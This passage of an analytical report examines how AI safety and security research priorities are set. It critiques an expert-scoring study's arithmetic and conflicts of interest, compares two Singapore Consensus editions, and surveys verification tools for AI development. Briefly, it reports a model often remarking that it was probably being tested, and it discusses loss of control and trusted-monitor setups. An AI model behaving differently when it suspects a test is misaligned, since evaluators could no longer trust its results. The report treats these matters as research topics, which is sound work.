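Finally, two researchers counted the existing efforts on each project. They searched about five years of academic papers, government and think-tank reports, company blogs and software repositories. An effort counted if it addressed the project specifically and was large enough to make substantial progress, which ruled out student projects, hackathon demonstrations and purely conceptual papers. The researchers searched separately, then settled their disagreements.

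### The formula and its "+1"

Gekker and colleagues combined the three figures into a cost-effectiveness score:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" includes money, organisational complexity, the need for coordination and the difficulty of carrying out a project. This formula divides the whole project's value by the effort involved, whereas the promise score in the IAPS survey assumes a fixed budget.

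The "+1" stands for the new project that a reader might start. If three groups already work on a problem, a new one is the fourth, and the formula divides the value equally among them because there is no information about which is more capable. For example, a project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 10 scores 4 if nobody is working on it, 2 if one group is, and 1 if three are.

This is a reasonable way to avoid recommending work that others will do anyway, but it crudely assumes equal shares, so a large programme at a cloud company counts the same as a modest academic project. Some problems also need several groups, because one builds the tool and another has to check it.

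Missing a project distorts the score most when the count of existing efforts is low. If the researchers find none and miss one secret project, the score is twice what it should be, but if they find nine and miss a tenth, it is only 10% too high. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture confidential work in industry and government, although they made informal inquiries. They add that the count had the least influence of the three factors.

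### What happens when a 5 becomes 100

The team converted the importance scores before averaging them. A score of 1 became -10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. Gekker and colleagues explain that these values reflect the wording of the scoring guide, which they do not publish. Judging by the values, a 1 meant the project would do harm and a 2 meant it would achieve nothing.

A good argument for a scale like this is that some projects may matter ten times as much as others, which an ordinary five-point average cannot express. But the conversion strongly affects the results, because the step from 4 to 5 covers 90 of the scale's 110 points.

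Suppose ten people rate two projects. Seven give the first a 4 and three give it a 5, so its plain average is 4.3 and its converted average is 37. Five give the second a 5 and five give it a 1, so its plain average is 3 but its converted average is 45. In the study's actual results, 45 would have ranked fourth and 37 eighth, so a project that half the panel considered harmful would have ranked above one that everyone considered important.

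That order is correct if the enthusiasts meant that the project was ten times as valuable as one scored 4, and the critics meant that it would do only a little harm. But a panellist choosing between 4 and 5 may not have had a factor of ten in mind.

The conversion also means that a favourable rating can lower a project's rank, because a 4 converts to only 10 points. The deterrence strategy came first, with a converted average of 46.89. Its published average and standard deviations fit nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If a tenth participant had given it a 4, its plain average would have stayed at exactly 4, but its converted average would have fallen to 43.2, putting it in third place.

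Confidential computing ranked fourth. Judging by its figures, it received four 5s and seven 4s, a plain average of 4.36. It ranked below the deterrence strategy because 5s made up a smaller share of its ratings, though both received four.

Gekker and colleagues noticed that the conversion distorts measures of disagreement. In their example, the group of seven 4s and three 5s has a standard deviation of 0.48 on the original scale and 43.5 on the converted one. They therefore measured disagreement on the original scale and showed it as shades of red beside each project. They kept the converted scale for importance and list as a limitation that it may amplify extreme ratings.

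### The two top-ten lists

The tables give the ten highest scores on each measure, before the team merged any projects. The last column divides importance by cost-effectiveness, which gives approximately effort × (existing efforts + 1). A higher number means the project is harder, more groups already work on it, or both.

**Highest importance**

| Rank | Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (efforts + 1) |
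|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| 2 | Government intelligence on threats for AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 | 330 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 | 1,500 |
| 4 | Confidential computing for key parts of AI systems | 42.73 | 0.02 | 2,100 |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 | 340 |
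| 6 | Public-private investment in secure AI | 38.50 | 0.17 | 230 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 0.08 | 470 |
| 8 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using models | 35.54 | 0.03 | 1,200 |
| 10 | Provable prevention of specific dangerous actions by AI | 35.20 | 0.03 | 1,200 |

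**Highest cost-effectiveness**

| Rank | Project | Cost-effectiveness | Importance | Effort × (efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hub for AI security resources | 2.29 | 8.75 | 4 |
| 2 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 1.74 | 36.83 | 21 |
| 3 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 1.27 | 18.00 | 14 |
| 4 | Recommendations for responding to AI security incidents | 1.00 | 11.50 | 12 |
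| 5 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 | 33.14 | 39 |
| 6 | Modelling how AI could attack the systems that host it | 0.65 | 29.13 | 45 |
| 7 | Protocols for reporting AI security incidents | 0.59 | 32.50 | 55 |
| 8 | Technical standards for securing AI models | 0.54 | 32.50 | 60 |
| 9 | Method for linking cyberattack capabilities to effects on society | 0.53 | 13.18 | 25 |
| 10 | Common terms for AI security and related fields | 0.51 | 15.20 | 30 |

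Only the protocols for assessment and auditing appear in both tables. Most of the cost-effective projects would produce documents (guides, specifications, frameworks and definitions), while most of the important ones need new hardware, long research or government action. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* draws a similar contrast and adds that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out.

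### Effort drives the cost-effectiveness ranking

Confidential computing has almost five times the resource hub's importance score, but the hub's cost-effectiveness score is about a hundred times higher. The hub would be an open collection of tools, guidance and training material, and Gekker and colleagues suggest that one person or a small team could start it.

Differences in importance are too small to explain that gap. Across the 20 projects with published figures, importance varies by a factor of about five, while effort × (existing efforts + 1) varies by a factor of more than 400. Even if all 20 projects were equally important, nine of the ten most cost-effective would stay in the top ten. Only technical standards would drop out, replaced by government background checks for staff in sensitive roles.

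Gekker and colleagues do not publish the effort scale or the separate figures for effort and existing efforts, so readers cannot tell exactly how much each contributes to this variation. If the experts had rated effort from 1 to 5 and the team had used those ratings directly, effort could differ by a factor of five at most. The number of existing efforts, plus one, would then have to be about 90 times higher for confidential computing than for the hub, which is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the count had the least influence. The effort scale must therefore have covered a very wide range, perhaps rising by powers of ten as the importance scale does.

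The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore depends mainly on seven people's quick estimates. Because the scale is wide, a single estimate could change an average a lot. If six experts put a project's effort at 10 and the seventh put it at 1,000, the average would be about 151. The team did not adjust for outliers. The seven also had to judge very different kinds of work, from chip design to negotiations between government departments, and nobody is likely to know all of it well.

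Confidential computing may score low partly because it is popular. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Such work lowers the score because importance is divided by effort. But the team also cites leading developers' interest as a reason to think the problem matters, and describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems ready for everyday use. A funder who looked only at the ratio might conclude that the field needs no help, even though specific gaps remain, such as the lack of common ways to check that the protected hardware is genuine.

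A high ratio of importance to effort also doesn't show how large the benefit is. The panel judged a resource hub about a fifth as important as confidential computing, and once a good hub exists, a second one adds little. A funder with a small budget could reasonably start with the cheap projects, but one with a large budget could pay for all of them and would still need the importance list to decide how to spend the rest of its money.

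### One vote put the resource hub first

The hub's top ranking is less secure than it looks from its score. With no more than 14 raters, the published average and standard deviations fit only one set of twelve scores: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The plain average of these scores is 2.75, below the middle of the scale, and ten of the twelve raters gave the hub a 3 or less.

After the conversion, the single 5 accounts for 8.33 of the hub's 8.75 importance points. If that person had given it a 4, the hub's importance would have fallen to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.33. The hub would have dropped from first place to below background checks, which ranked eleventh with 0.48.

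The hub may still be worth building because it would take so little effort. But the panel as a whole did not think it mattered much, and a reader who sees it at the top of a list drawn up by "more than 20" experts probably wouldn't realize that.

A single rating can also change the order of the importance list. If one of twelve raters changes a project's rating from a 4 to a 5, the project gains 7.5 points, and only about two points separate tenth place from eleventh. Gekker and colleagues warn that small groups make the estimates sensitive to individual judgements, but they do not show how the lists would change if ratings were converted to points differently.

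### How 68 projects became 18 priority areas

The study's chapters cover 18 priority areas, but the selection steps that Gekker and colleagues describe give 17. They took the top ten from each list. Two areas, the assessment protocols and the risk management framework for AI agents, were on both lists, which left 18. They then merged three projects on sharing information into one area, which left 16, and added one more to restore the balance between the lists.

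The full table of scores shows that the final number of projects is correct but the explanation for it is wrong. The risk management framework ranked eleventh for importance, outside the top ten, so only the assessment protocols were on both lists. The two lists therefore contained 19 different projects. The merger removed two, and adding background checks brought the total to 18.

The published top tens differ from the raw scores in more important ways. The risk management framework moved up to tenth in importance because the merger had freed a place. The cost-effectiveness list omits the assessment protocols, although they had the second-highest score, 1.74, and background checks filled the last place. A footnote acknowledges the omission and refers readers to the description of how projects were selected, which doesn't explain it. Someone who reads only the summary would see that the protocols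 ranked seventh in importance, but not that they were the only project to score in the top ten on both measures. Irregular's announcement does list "assessment protocols" among the most cost-effective priorities, which matches the raw scores.

The merged area, information and incident sharing, has the opposite problem because it looks better than any of its parts. The study ranks it second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Its importance rank comes from sharing government intelligence with developers, which scored only 0.14 for cost-effectiveness. Its cost-effectiveness rank comes from writing protocols for reporting incidents, which scored 32.50 for importance and missed the importance top ten. No single project earned both ranks, so a funder who chose the area because it ranked well on both measures would still have to choose between the two projects.

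### Who stood to gain

Three of the authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, and two of them founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular sells simulated attacks, model evaluations, security assessments and audits. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its clients, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) adds Google. The study's disclosure statement names four recommendations that match the company's services: specifications for red-teaming, protocols for assessment and auditing, public-private partnerships, and security standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

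Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The statement links three more areas to the start-up's business: risk management for agents, permission frameworks and formal verification. In total, seven of the 18 priority areas could expand the market for a company that an author helps to run or works for.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for clinical trials, points out that a conflict of interest is a risk of undue influence and does not indicate wrongdoing. The overlap has an innocent explanation, since people who think a problem is important may start a company to solve it. Irregular also lost a second place for one of its own services when the assessment protocols were left out of the published cost-effectiveness list. The chapter on those protocols argues that government red-teaming can be better than commercial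 red-teaming, which does little to promote Irregular's services. However, the chapter on red-teaming proposes criteria for approving elite teams in advance, and an established company would be well placed to meet them.

RAND has a different kind of interest in the study, which relies on RAND's own scale of security levels and recommends that "neutral third-parties, such as RAND" bring governments and companies together to write standards. The disclosure statement does not list this interest among the conflicts, and RAND ran the review meant to control those conflicts.

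For that review, RAND chose people with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. After reading the disclosure statement, the reviewers had to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the companies involved, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

Gekker and colleagues justify this approach by citing research in which knowledge of authors' conflicts of interest made reviewers more critical. But *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019), a large randomised trial, found that disclosure made no difference to any of the quality ratings reviewers gave to real manuscripts. The reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them, yet the scores they thought they would have given otherwise averaged 2.67, almost the same as their actual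 average of 2.69.

UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) reports that the trial covered nearly 1,500 papers submitted to a journal of emergency medicine, and suggests that the reviewers lacked clear guidance on what to do with the information. RAND's reviewers had specific questions to answer, so they may have done better, though the trial did not test giving reviewers such questions.

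A careful reviewer can catch a recommendation that goes beyond the evidence or a scoring rule that plainly favours one company. Review matters here because the workshop scored only short project descriptions. Individual authors wrote the detailed proposals afterwards, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the discussion. For example, the panel never voted on the plan to approve red teams in advance, so the review was the main independent check on it.

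Reviewers who join at the end cannot undo the choices that shaped the scores. They cannot know which projects a different team would have put on the initial list, or how 14 other people would have voted. The study also does not disclose the raters' financial interests, although half the workshop's participants came from industry. Gekker and colleagues screened the chapter authors for conflicts of interest but mention no such check on the raters.

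Medicine has a stricter remedy for competing interests. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reviews of existing research, recommends that authors report how they managed such interests in particular parts of the work, for example by barring a researcher from assessing their own study. The equivalent here would have been to keep Irregular's staff from designing the workshop or editing chapters on services the company sells.

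## Conferences that agree on a shared list

A consensus conference has to find wording that all its participants can accept, whereas a scoring panel can rank research areas despite disagreement by averaging its members' ratings. Singapore has hosted two such conferences on AI safety research. The first produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and the second produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026).

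Both editions cover technical research on making general-purpose AI safer. This field overlaps with technical AI governance but is broader, as is the subject of the IAPS survey. Policy research is out of scope, so the contributors never had to compare better tests with policy options such as a stronger regulator.

### From draft to published text

In 2025, a planning committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft. It combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* with those in at least 13 other lists and reviews, including ones by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI institute, and Reuel and colleagues. The organisers sent the draft to all participants, who commented in writing and at a one-day meeting on 26 April. The writers revised the text over several rounds. Singapore AISI announced the result in a notice of the same name (2025) on 8 May, 12 days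 after the meeting.

The 2026 edition updates that text. Its three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The steering committee and participants again commented in writing and in person, this time at a meeting on 18 and 19 May, and the writers again revised the text several times.

Starting from a prepared draft steers participants towards what it already contains, as in the Irregular and RAND workshop. It also makes the Singapore list less independent of other lists, because two of the sources for the 2025 draft, the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues and the review by Anwar and colleagues, also supplied many of the areas in the IAPS survey. If both panels favour a topic, some of the agreement may come from these shared sources.

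The 2025 committee had three members from American universities, two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, two from the Montreal research institute Mila, and one from Singapore. All eight stayed on in 2026, and six people joined them: three from Chinese organisations, two from Singapore, and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Judging by their listed affiliations, none of the 14 works in Europe, India, Africa or Latin America.

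More than 100 people took part each time, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. They came from universities, AI developers, government bodies and civil society. The 2025 contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but nobody from China's large AI companies. In 2026, people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined. People from the EU's AI Office and the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea took part in both years. Nobody from a US federal agency appears on either list of contributors.

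All participants contributed as individuals, so a researcher from Huawei or OpenAI can help write that companies should share incident reports without committing their employer to share any.

### What counted as agreement

The 2026 edition describes itself as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". It doesn't define broad consensus, whereas the MIT Delphi team set a numerical threshold for agreement. The Singapore document reports no vote and includes no dissenting statements, so readers cannot tell whether an entry had nearly everyone's support or a modest majority's. Some participants may have said nothing about a passage because they agreed with it, and others because they had not read it closely.

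The organisers also had a reason to look for agreement. The Singapore Conference on AI states on its page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the 2025 text was meant to "demonstrate substantial consensus" around important research areas. People with that aim tend to soften disputed sentences until nobody objects.

The 2026 edition concludes by welcoming a high level of agreement on priorities, but concedes that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. This is a large concession for a list of priorities, because the contributors seem to have agreed only that each area deserves research, not on which should come first.

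Some doubts remain as caveats within the entries. One entry covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model functions internally. It includes a caveat that both sceptics and enthusiasts could accept: it is unclear whether the techniques offer much practical value beyond simpler methods.

Experts disagreed even more deeply about loss of control, where AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which said that some experts thought this implausible within several years and others thought it likely. The edition concluded that the field needed better ways to assess the risk, which both camps could support for opposite reasons. The corresponding chapter of the 2026 edition omits the passage on disagreement. The dispute had probably not ended, since the MIT Delphi panel, which finished in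 late 2025, still disagreed most sharply about catastrophic outcomes.

### From three areas to four

The 2025 list divides research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers methods for building a safe system, from defining how it should behave to checking that it does. Control means monitoring a running system and stepping in when something goes wrong. The 2026 list adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which prepares society for the failures and misuse that the other three do not prevent.

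| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee** | 8 people | 14 people |
| **Main areas** | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| **Societal resilience** | One paragraph at the end of the control chapter | A chapter with three parts |
| **Open-weight models** | Part of a passage on robustness | A subsection of their own |
| **AI agents** | Scattered passages | Three subsections and a companion report |
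| **Guide for policymakers** | None | A note covering seven policy areas |

The writers attribute the change to the growing number of incidents, which they think shows that prevention alone is not enough. But part of the new chapter is older material. Ecosystem monitoring, which includes watermarking AI-generated images and tracking where AI chips go, was moved there from the control chapter. The parts on incident response and on infrastructure for agents contain more new material.

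The 2026 edition gives more weight to misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. It reports that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries help defenders only if they can write and install fixes before attackers find the same vulnerabilities. The edition therefore calls for research on faster patching and harder tests of models' cyber abilities.

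Open-weight models gained importance because the writers estimate that they trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and ban users, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its filters and retrain it. In 2025 the writers noted that a few dozen steps of retraining on harmful data could often undo tampering protections. In 2026 they reported that the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge resisted several hundred steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, but neither level of resistance would stop a determined person for long.

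Another concern is systems that resist oversight. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may not fully understand the supervision. The writers want tests that models cannot tell apart from real use, and ways to check the supervising systems.

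The 2026 edition does not explain why it dropped entries from the 2025 list. The 2025 edition had entries on measurement science for AI risk, on making small targeted edits to a model, and on corrigibility, which means building systems that let authorised people correct them or shut them down. None of these has its own entry in 2026. The companion report discusses shutdown, but as a practice for today's agents rather than the theoretical problem it was in 2025. A researcher in one of these areas cannot tell whether the contributors lost faith in it, found it less urgent or ran out of space. The ratings in a scored list would give some indication.

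### What rivals can afford to share

Both editions argue that companies and countries can cooperate on some safety research even while they compete on AI. They call such topics "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to aviation safety. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers, but they share safety information and standards. A serious accident can make people wary of flying with anyone, and a manufacturer gains little advantage from knowing how to prevent accidents if its rival knows too.

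The comparison works well for some entries. Developers could share filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data, since the filters are easy to pass on and no developer benefits from having those instructions in its data. Shared reports of serious incidents would resemble the accident data that aircraft manufacturers pool.

But the definition became weaker between the two editions. In 2025, an area of mutual interest was research that developers would find it "in their self-interest to share widely". In 2026, it is research that they have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". Research can meet the 2026 definition without being worth a developer's time. The cited paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI safety is a public good, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety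 and global health. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each of them has a reason to let others pay. If AI safety is a public good, research that everybody wants could still go unfunded.

Sharing can also help a rival directly. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute develop a joint test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A demanding test needs difficult questions and correct answers. Sharing them would reveal which steps each institute's experts consider hardest and perhaps how to get past them, which is more dangerous than anything a competitor could learn from an aircraft accident report.

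The 2025 edition acknowledges part of this problem. It says that telling others about a newly discovered danger might be in everyone's interest, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition describes better tests of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest and omits this warning. The 2026 summary makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but knowledge about weapons can be dangerous without being a trade secret.

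The most careful treatment of the problem is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which both editions cite. They identify four risks: joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and which also makes models perform better. A leading country that shared an advance of this kind could lose some of its lead, because it could not share the safety improvement without also sharing the performance improvement.

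Bucknall and colleagues also describe a case where the two could be separated. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The two institutes in the example above could similarly agree on how long testers work with a model and which result should delay its release, while each keeps its own questions secret.

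Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification (ways to check what others are doing with AI) and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. They give tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as an example of sensitive work. The Singapore Consensus cites their paper to support cooperation on "certain" risk evaluations as well, but doesn't specify which ones. Whoever negotiates an actual project will have to decide that, which is the hardest question. The paper is not fully independent support, since Bengio and one of the Consensus's lead writers are among its co-authors.

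### The same research sorted by policy area

The 2026 edition opens with a note that sorts the research by policy area, because chapters called "development" and "control" are of little use to an official responsible for child protection. The note covers seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For each, it explains what is at stake and lists the research that experts consider most urgent, with section numbers for the details.

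In biological and chemical security, the first priority listed is uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to a model to see how much it helps them with a task such as planning an attack. The list also includes setting practical thresholds for how much help is unacceptable, because without them a developer would not know how to act on the results. The other priorities are filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from open models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

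These priorities would protect against an attack at different points. Filtering happens before training and removal happens after it, while uplift studies can take place before release. DNA screening could still stop an attacker who already has a dangerous model. A funder might want to support some of each, since any one of them could fail.

The evidence for them is uneven, though. Kyle O'Brien and co-authors (a different team from the one behind the IAPS survey) found that filtering text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did. According to the main text, researchers do not yet know which other capabilities filtering works for, and experiments with it are slow and expensive. Several hundred steps of retraining undo removal methods, as described above. This could be a reason to spend more on removal, because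 the gap is large, or less, because years of effort have achieved little. Respondents to the IAPS survey had to take a position on such questions when they rated tractability, but the Singapore contributors did not have to.

On child safety, the writers consider the science comparatively mature and think the main constraints are limited standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. They want filters for abuse material in training data, reliable ways to stop models from producing fake nude images of real people, tools that identify AI-generated content, and better measurement of the harm. According to UNICEF figures they cite, 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

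Watermarking is an example of what the Consensus means by adoption. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks an image as AI-generated. People can remove it by altering the image, so there is still research to do. But the main text describes standardisation and integration into everyday applications as the largest barrier. More research money would not by itself make a company add watermarks, while a law or an industry standard might. Studying which would work better is policy research, which the Consensus leaves out.

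The note is also the closest thing to a shortlist. It refers to 16 of the main text's 21 subsections and covers a seventeenth, on infrastructure for identifying agents, under the wrong section number. It leaves out the four on truthfulness, interactions between multiple agents, mathematical guarantees of safety, and understanding how models work internally. The omission may mean that these were judged less urgent, or only that they do not belong to a single policy area. The note does not explain how its priorities were chosen.

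### Ten principles for AI agents

The companion report is more about how to manage AI agents now than what to research next. Its ten principles cover agents from design to daily use.

| Stage | Principle | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Least privilege | Give an agent only the permissions that its current task requires |
| | Traceable identity | Show which agent acted, for whom and with what authority |
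| | Auditability | Keep records that let others reconstruct what it did |
| **Testing** | Validated deployment | Match the conditions for release to the agent's autonomy and setting |
| | Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Prevent failures that arise when agents interact |
| **Operation** | Runtime assurance | Notice and contain behaviour outside authorised limits |
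| | Interruptibility | Let people stop, pause or reverse what an agent does |
| | Legibility | Make its reasoning understandable to the people affected |
| | Human oversight | Have people review high-stakes or irreversible actions |

One review compared company documents, research and government guidance to find points of agreement, meaning practices that several organisations had adopted or recommended independently. One of the strongest cases is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. Singapore's technology regulator and China's industry ministry both recommend it. OpenAI's coding agents have no network access by default, and Anthropic isolates its coding agent from sensitive files and the network.

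Agreement across documents is easier to check than agreement in a conference room, because anyone can look up the documents. It shows what organisations recommend or report doing, but not whether those practices prevent harm. The paper describes its findings as exploratory and acknowledges that some principles, particularly multi-agent stability, rest on less experience than others.

### Agreement without a budget

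The main advantage of the Singapore process is that people from rival countries and companies worked on the same text. A foundation that wants American and Chinese researchers to study incident reporting together can point to a document that contributors from both countries helped write. An official can cite it without seeming to favour one company's agenda. The IAPS survey, in which hardly any officials took part, does not give foundations and officials the same political protection.

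The writers acknowledge that they drafted the text in English and that people from some parts of the world were not involved. They add that the conversation also excludes the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. They do not explain how the organisers chose the participants.

For a funder, the bigger difficulty is that the list contains no ranking, costs or deadlines. Dividing $10 million equally among the 21 subsections would give each about $480,000. That might pay for a small team for a year or two in some areas but achieve almost nothing in others, such as work that requires new hardware.

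The lack of a budget probably also made agreement easier. Adding a research area takes no money from the others, so contributors have little reason to object, whereas a ranking would have put some contributors' areas below others. It is hard to know how much the same people would still agree if they had to divide a fixed sum.

Some entries convey urgency. The writers think that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, and that government preparations against AI-enabled terrorism could be particularly important in the coming months. But they set no deadlines and make no one responsible for the work.

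Leaving out the ranking is defensible, because the result of a vote would have depended heavily on whom the organisers invited. For example, more than a fifth of the contributors listed outside the committee work for institutions in Singapore, so a simple vote would have given them far more influence than people from India or Japan. A ranking might also have driven away contributors who could accept the list but not its order. A funder can still ask a separate panel to score the list.

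That panel would first have to make the entries more specific. The goal in the entry on open-weight models is better estimates of the worst that a model could do after malicious retraining. The entry does not specify how much retraining the testers should try, how accurate their estimate should be, or when a developer would need it. Without those details, experts cannot judge what $10 million would achieve, and two of them could score the same entry very differently because they have different projects in mind.

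## How researchers set near-term goals for governance tools

An entry on a priority list becomes a goal when someone specifies what a tool must do, how well and by when. Researchers set these goals in several ways, and the method they choose affects which tools seem worth building. The clearest example is the verification of AI development, which means checking developers' claims without having to trust them. Specialists have been setting goals for verification since at least 2024, so there are now some results to compare with those goals.

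### What AI can do and what tools can do

In this work, "capability" can mean what AI systems will soon be able to do or what governance tools must be able to do by then. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind discussed both at a 2025 conference in Washington. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), Phuong projected that by 2027 AI agents would handle tasks that take a person a week. The goal for governance tools was a backup plan in case people could no longer monitor the agents themselves. Trusted AI systems would watch untrusted ones, and the agents would have limited access to other systems.

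A single test result can involve both meanings. At the next conference, in March 2026, Anka Reuel, lead author of the catalogue of open problems, gave the example of an AI agent that pre-screens people for benefits. A test might report 90% accuracy, but according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. The 90% estimates what the agent can do, while the wide range shows how little the test can do, so narrowing the range requires improving the test rather than the agent.

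FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran both conferences with three think tanks. Attendance grew from over 150 to over 200. At the first, Lennart Heim of RAND urged engineers to work on verification, and in *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (Heim, 2025) he said he hoped to see more of it within a year or two. By 2026, a recurring theme was that the tools policymakers rely on were not keeping pace with the demands on them.

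One basic gap, which Ben Bucknall of Oxford pointed out, is that chatbot users can't reliably tell which version of the model is answering, or whether it is the same one as yesterday. The company may switch to a compressed version at busy times without telling anyone. An outside evaluation is of limited use if nobody can show that the public is using the model the evaluators tested.

### Four ways to state a near-term goal

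The simplest way to set a near-term goal is to name a budget and a period, such as the $10 million over two years in the IAPS survey. A funder can act on this immediately, but it doesn't specify what the money should buy. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead says the finished system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $1 billion of hardware, these limits are $100 million and $10 million.

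A goal can also describe a function: what an outsider should be able to confirm, and what must stay hidden. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes checks on safety testing, evaluation results and computing resources that would not compromise a system's security or reveal proprietary information. A working paper from RAND is more specific. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and divided verification into four tasks:

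- confirm that a declared model and its outputs came about as the developer claims;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- account for all the computing in known data centres;
- confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues state many of their research challenges in the same form. One is to take the data that chips in a cluster exchange and verify that the cluster "executed only a claimed workload". An engineer can tell whether a tool does this more easily than whether it achieves a goal such as "better oversight". But the wording does not show how long the work will take or whether the rule being checked is worth enforcing. They caution that a developer could stay under a limit on training computation without addressing the risk the limit is meant to reduce.

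Another approach is to name a stage of technical readiness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from the readiness levels engineers use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a prototype or working system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are only concepts. Cloud companies' billing records are rated "currently deployable", while meters built into chips are rated "requires R&D".

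The "near-term" category on this scale includes identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power. These checks are technically simple but require competing companies to coordinate. That coordination could take longer than some engineering projects, so "near-term" does not refer to a date.

A tool's readiness also depends on who might try to cheat it, so researchers who set a readiness goal have to specify that too. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, so Ansari rates it as deployable there. But nobody has systematically tested it on people who disguise their training as something else, and Ansari rates it only as near-term for that use.

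Finally, researchers can work back from a forecast of AI progress. If they expect AI to have a dangerous ability in two years, they need a tool that works by then, even if a better one would be ready in six. Of the four approaches, this is the only one that bases the deadline on the problem instead of the tool or the funder.

### From open questions to estimates of time

In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or around AI chips that report on or restrict how the chips are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them. Chips could issue signed records of the work they do. They could show which other chips they are connected to, which matters because training a frontier model takes many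 chips with fast connections. They could report their location, as bills in the US Congress propose. They could stop or slow down unless the owner has a licence, which would expire after a set amount of computing.

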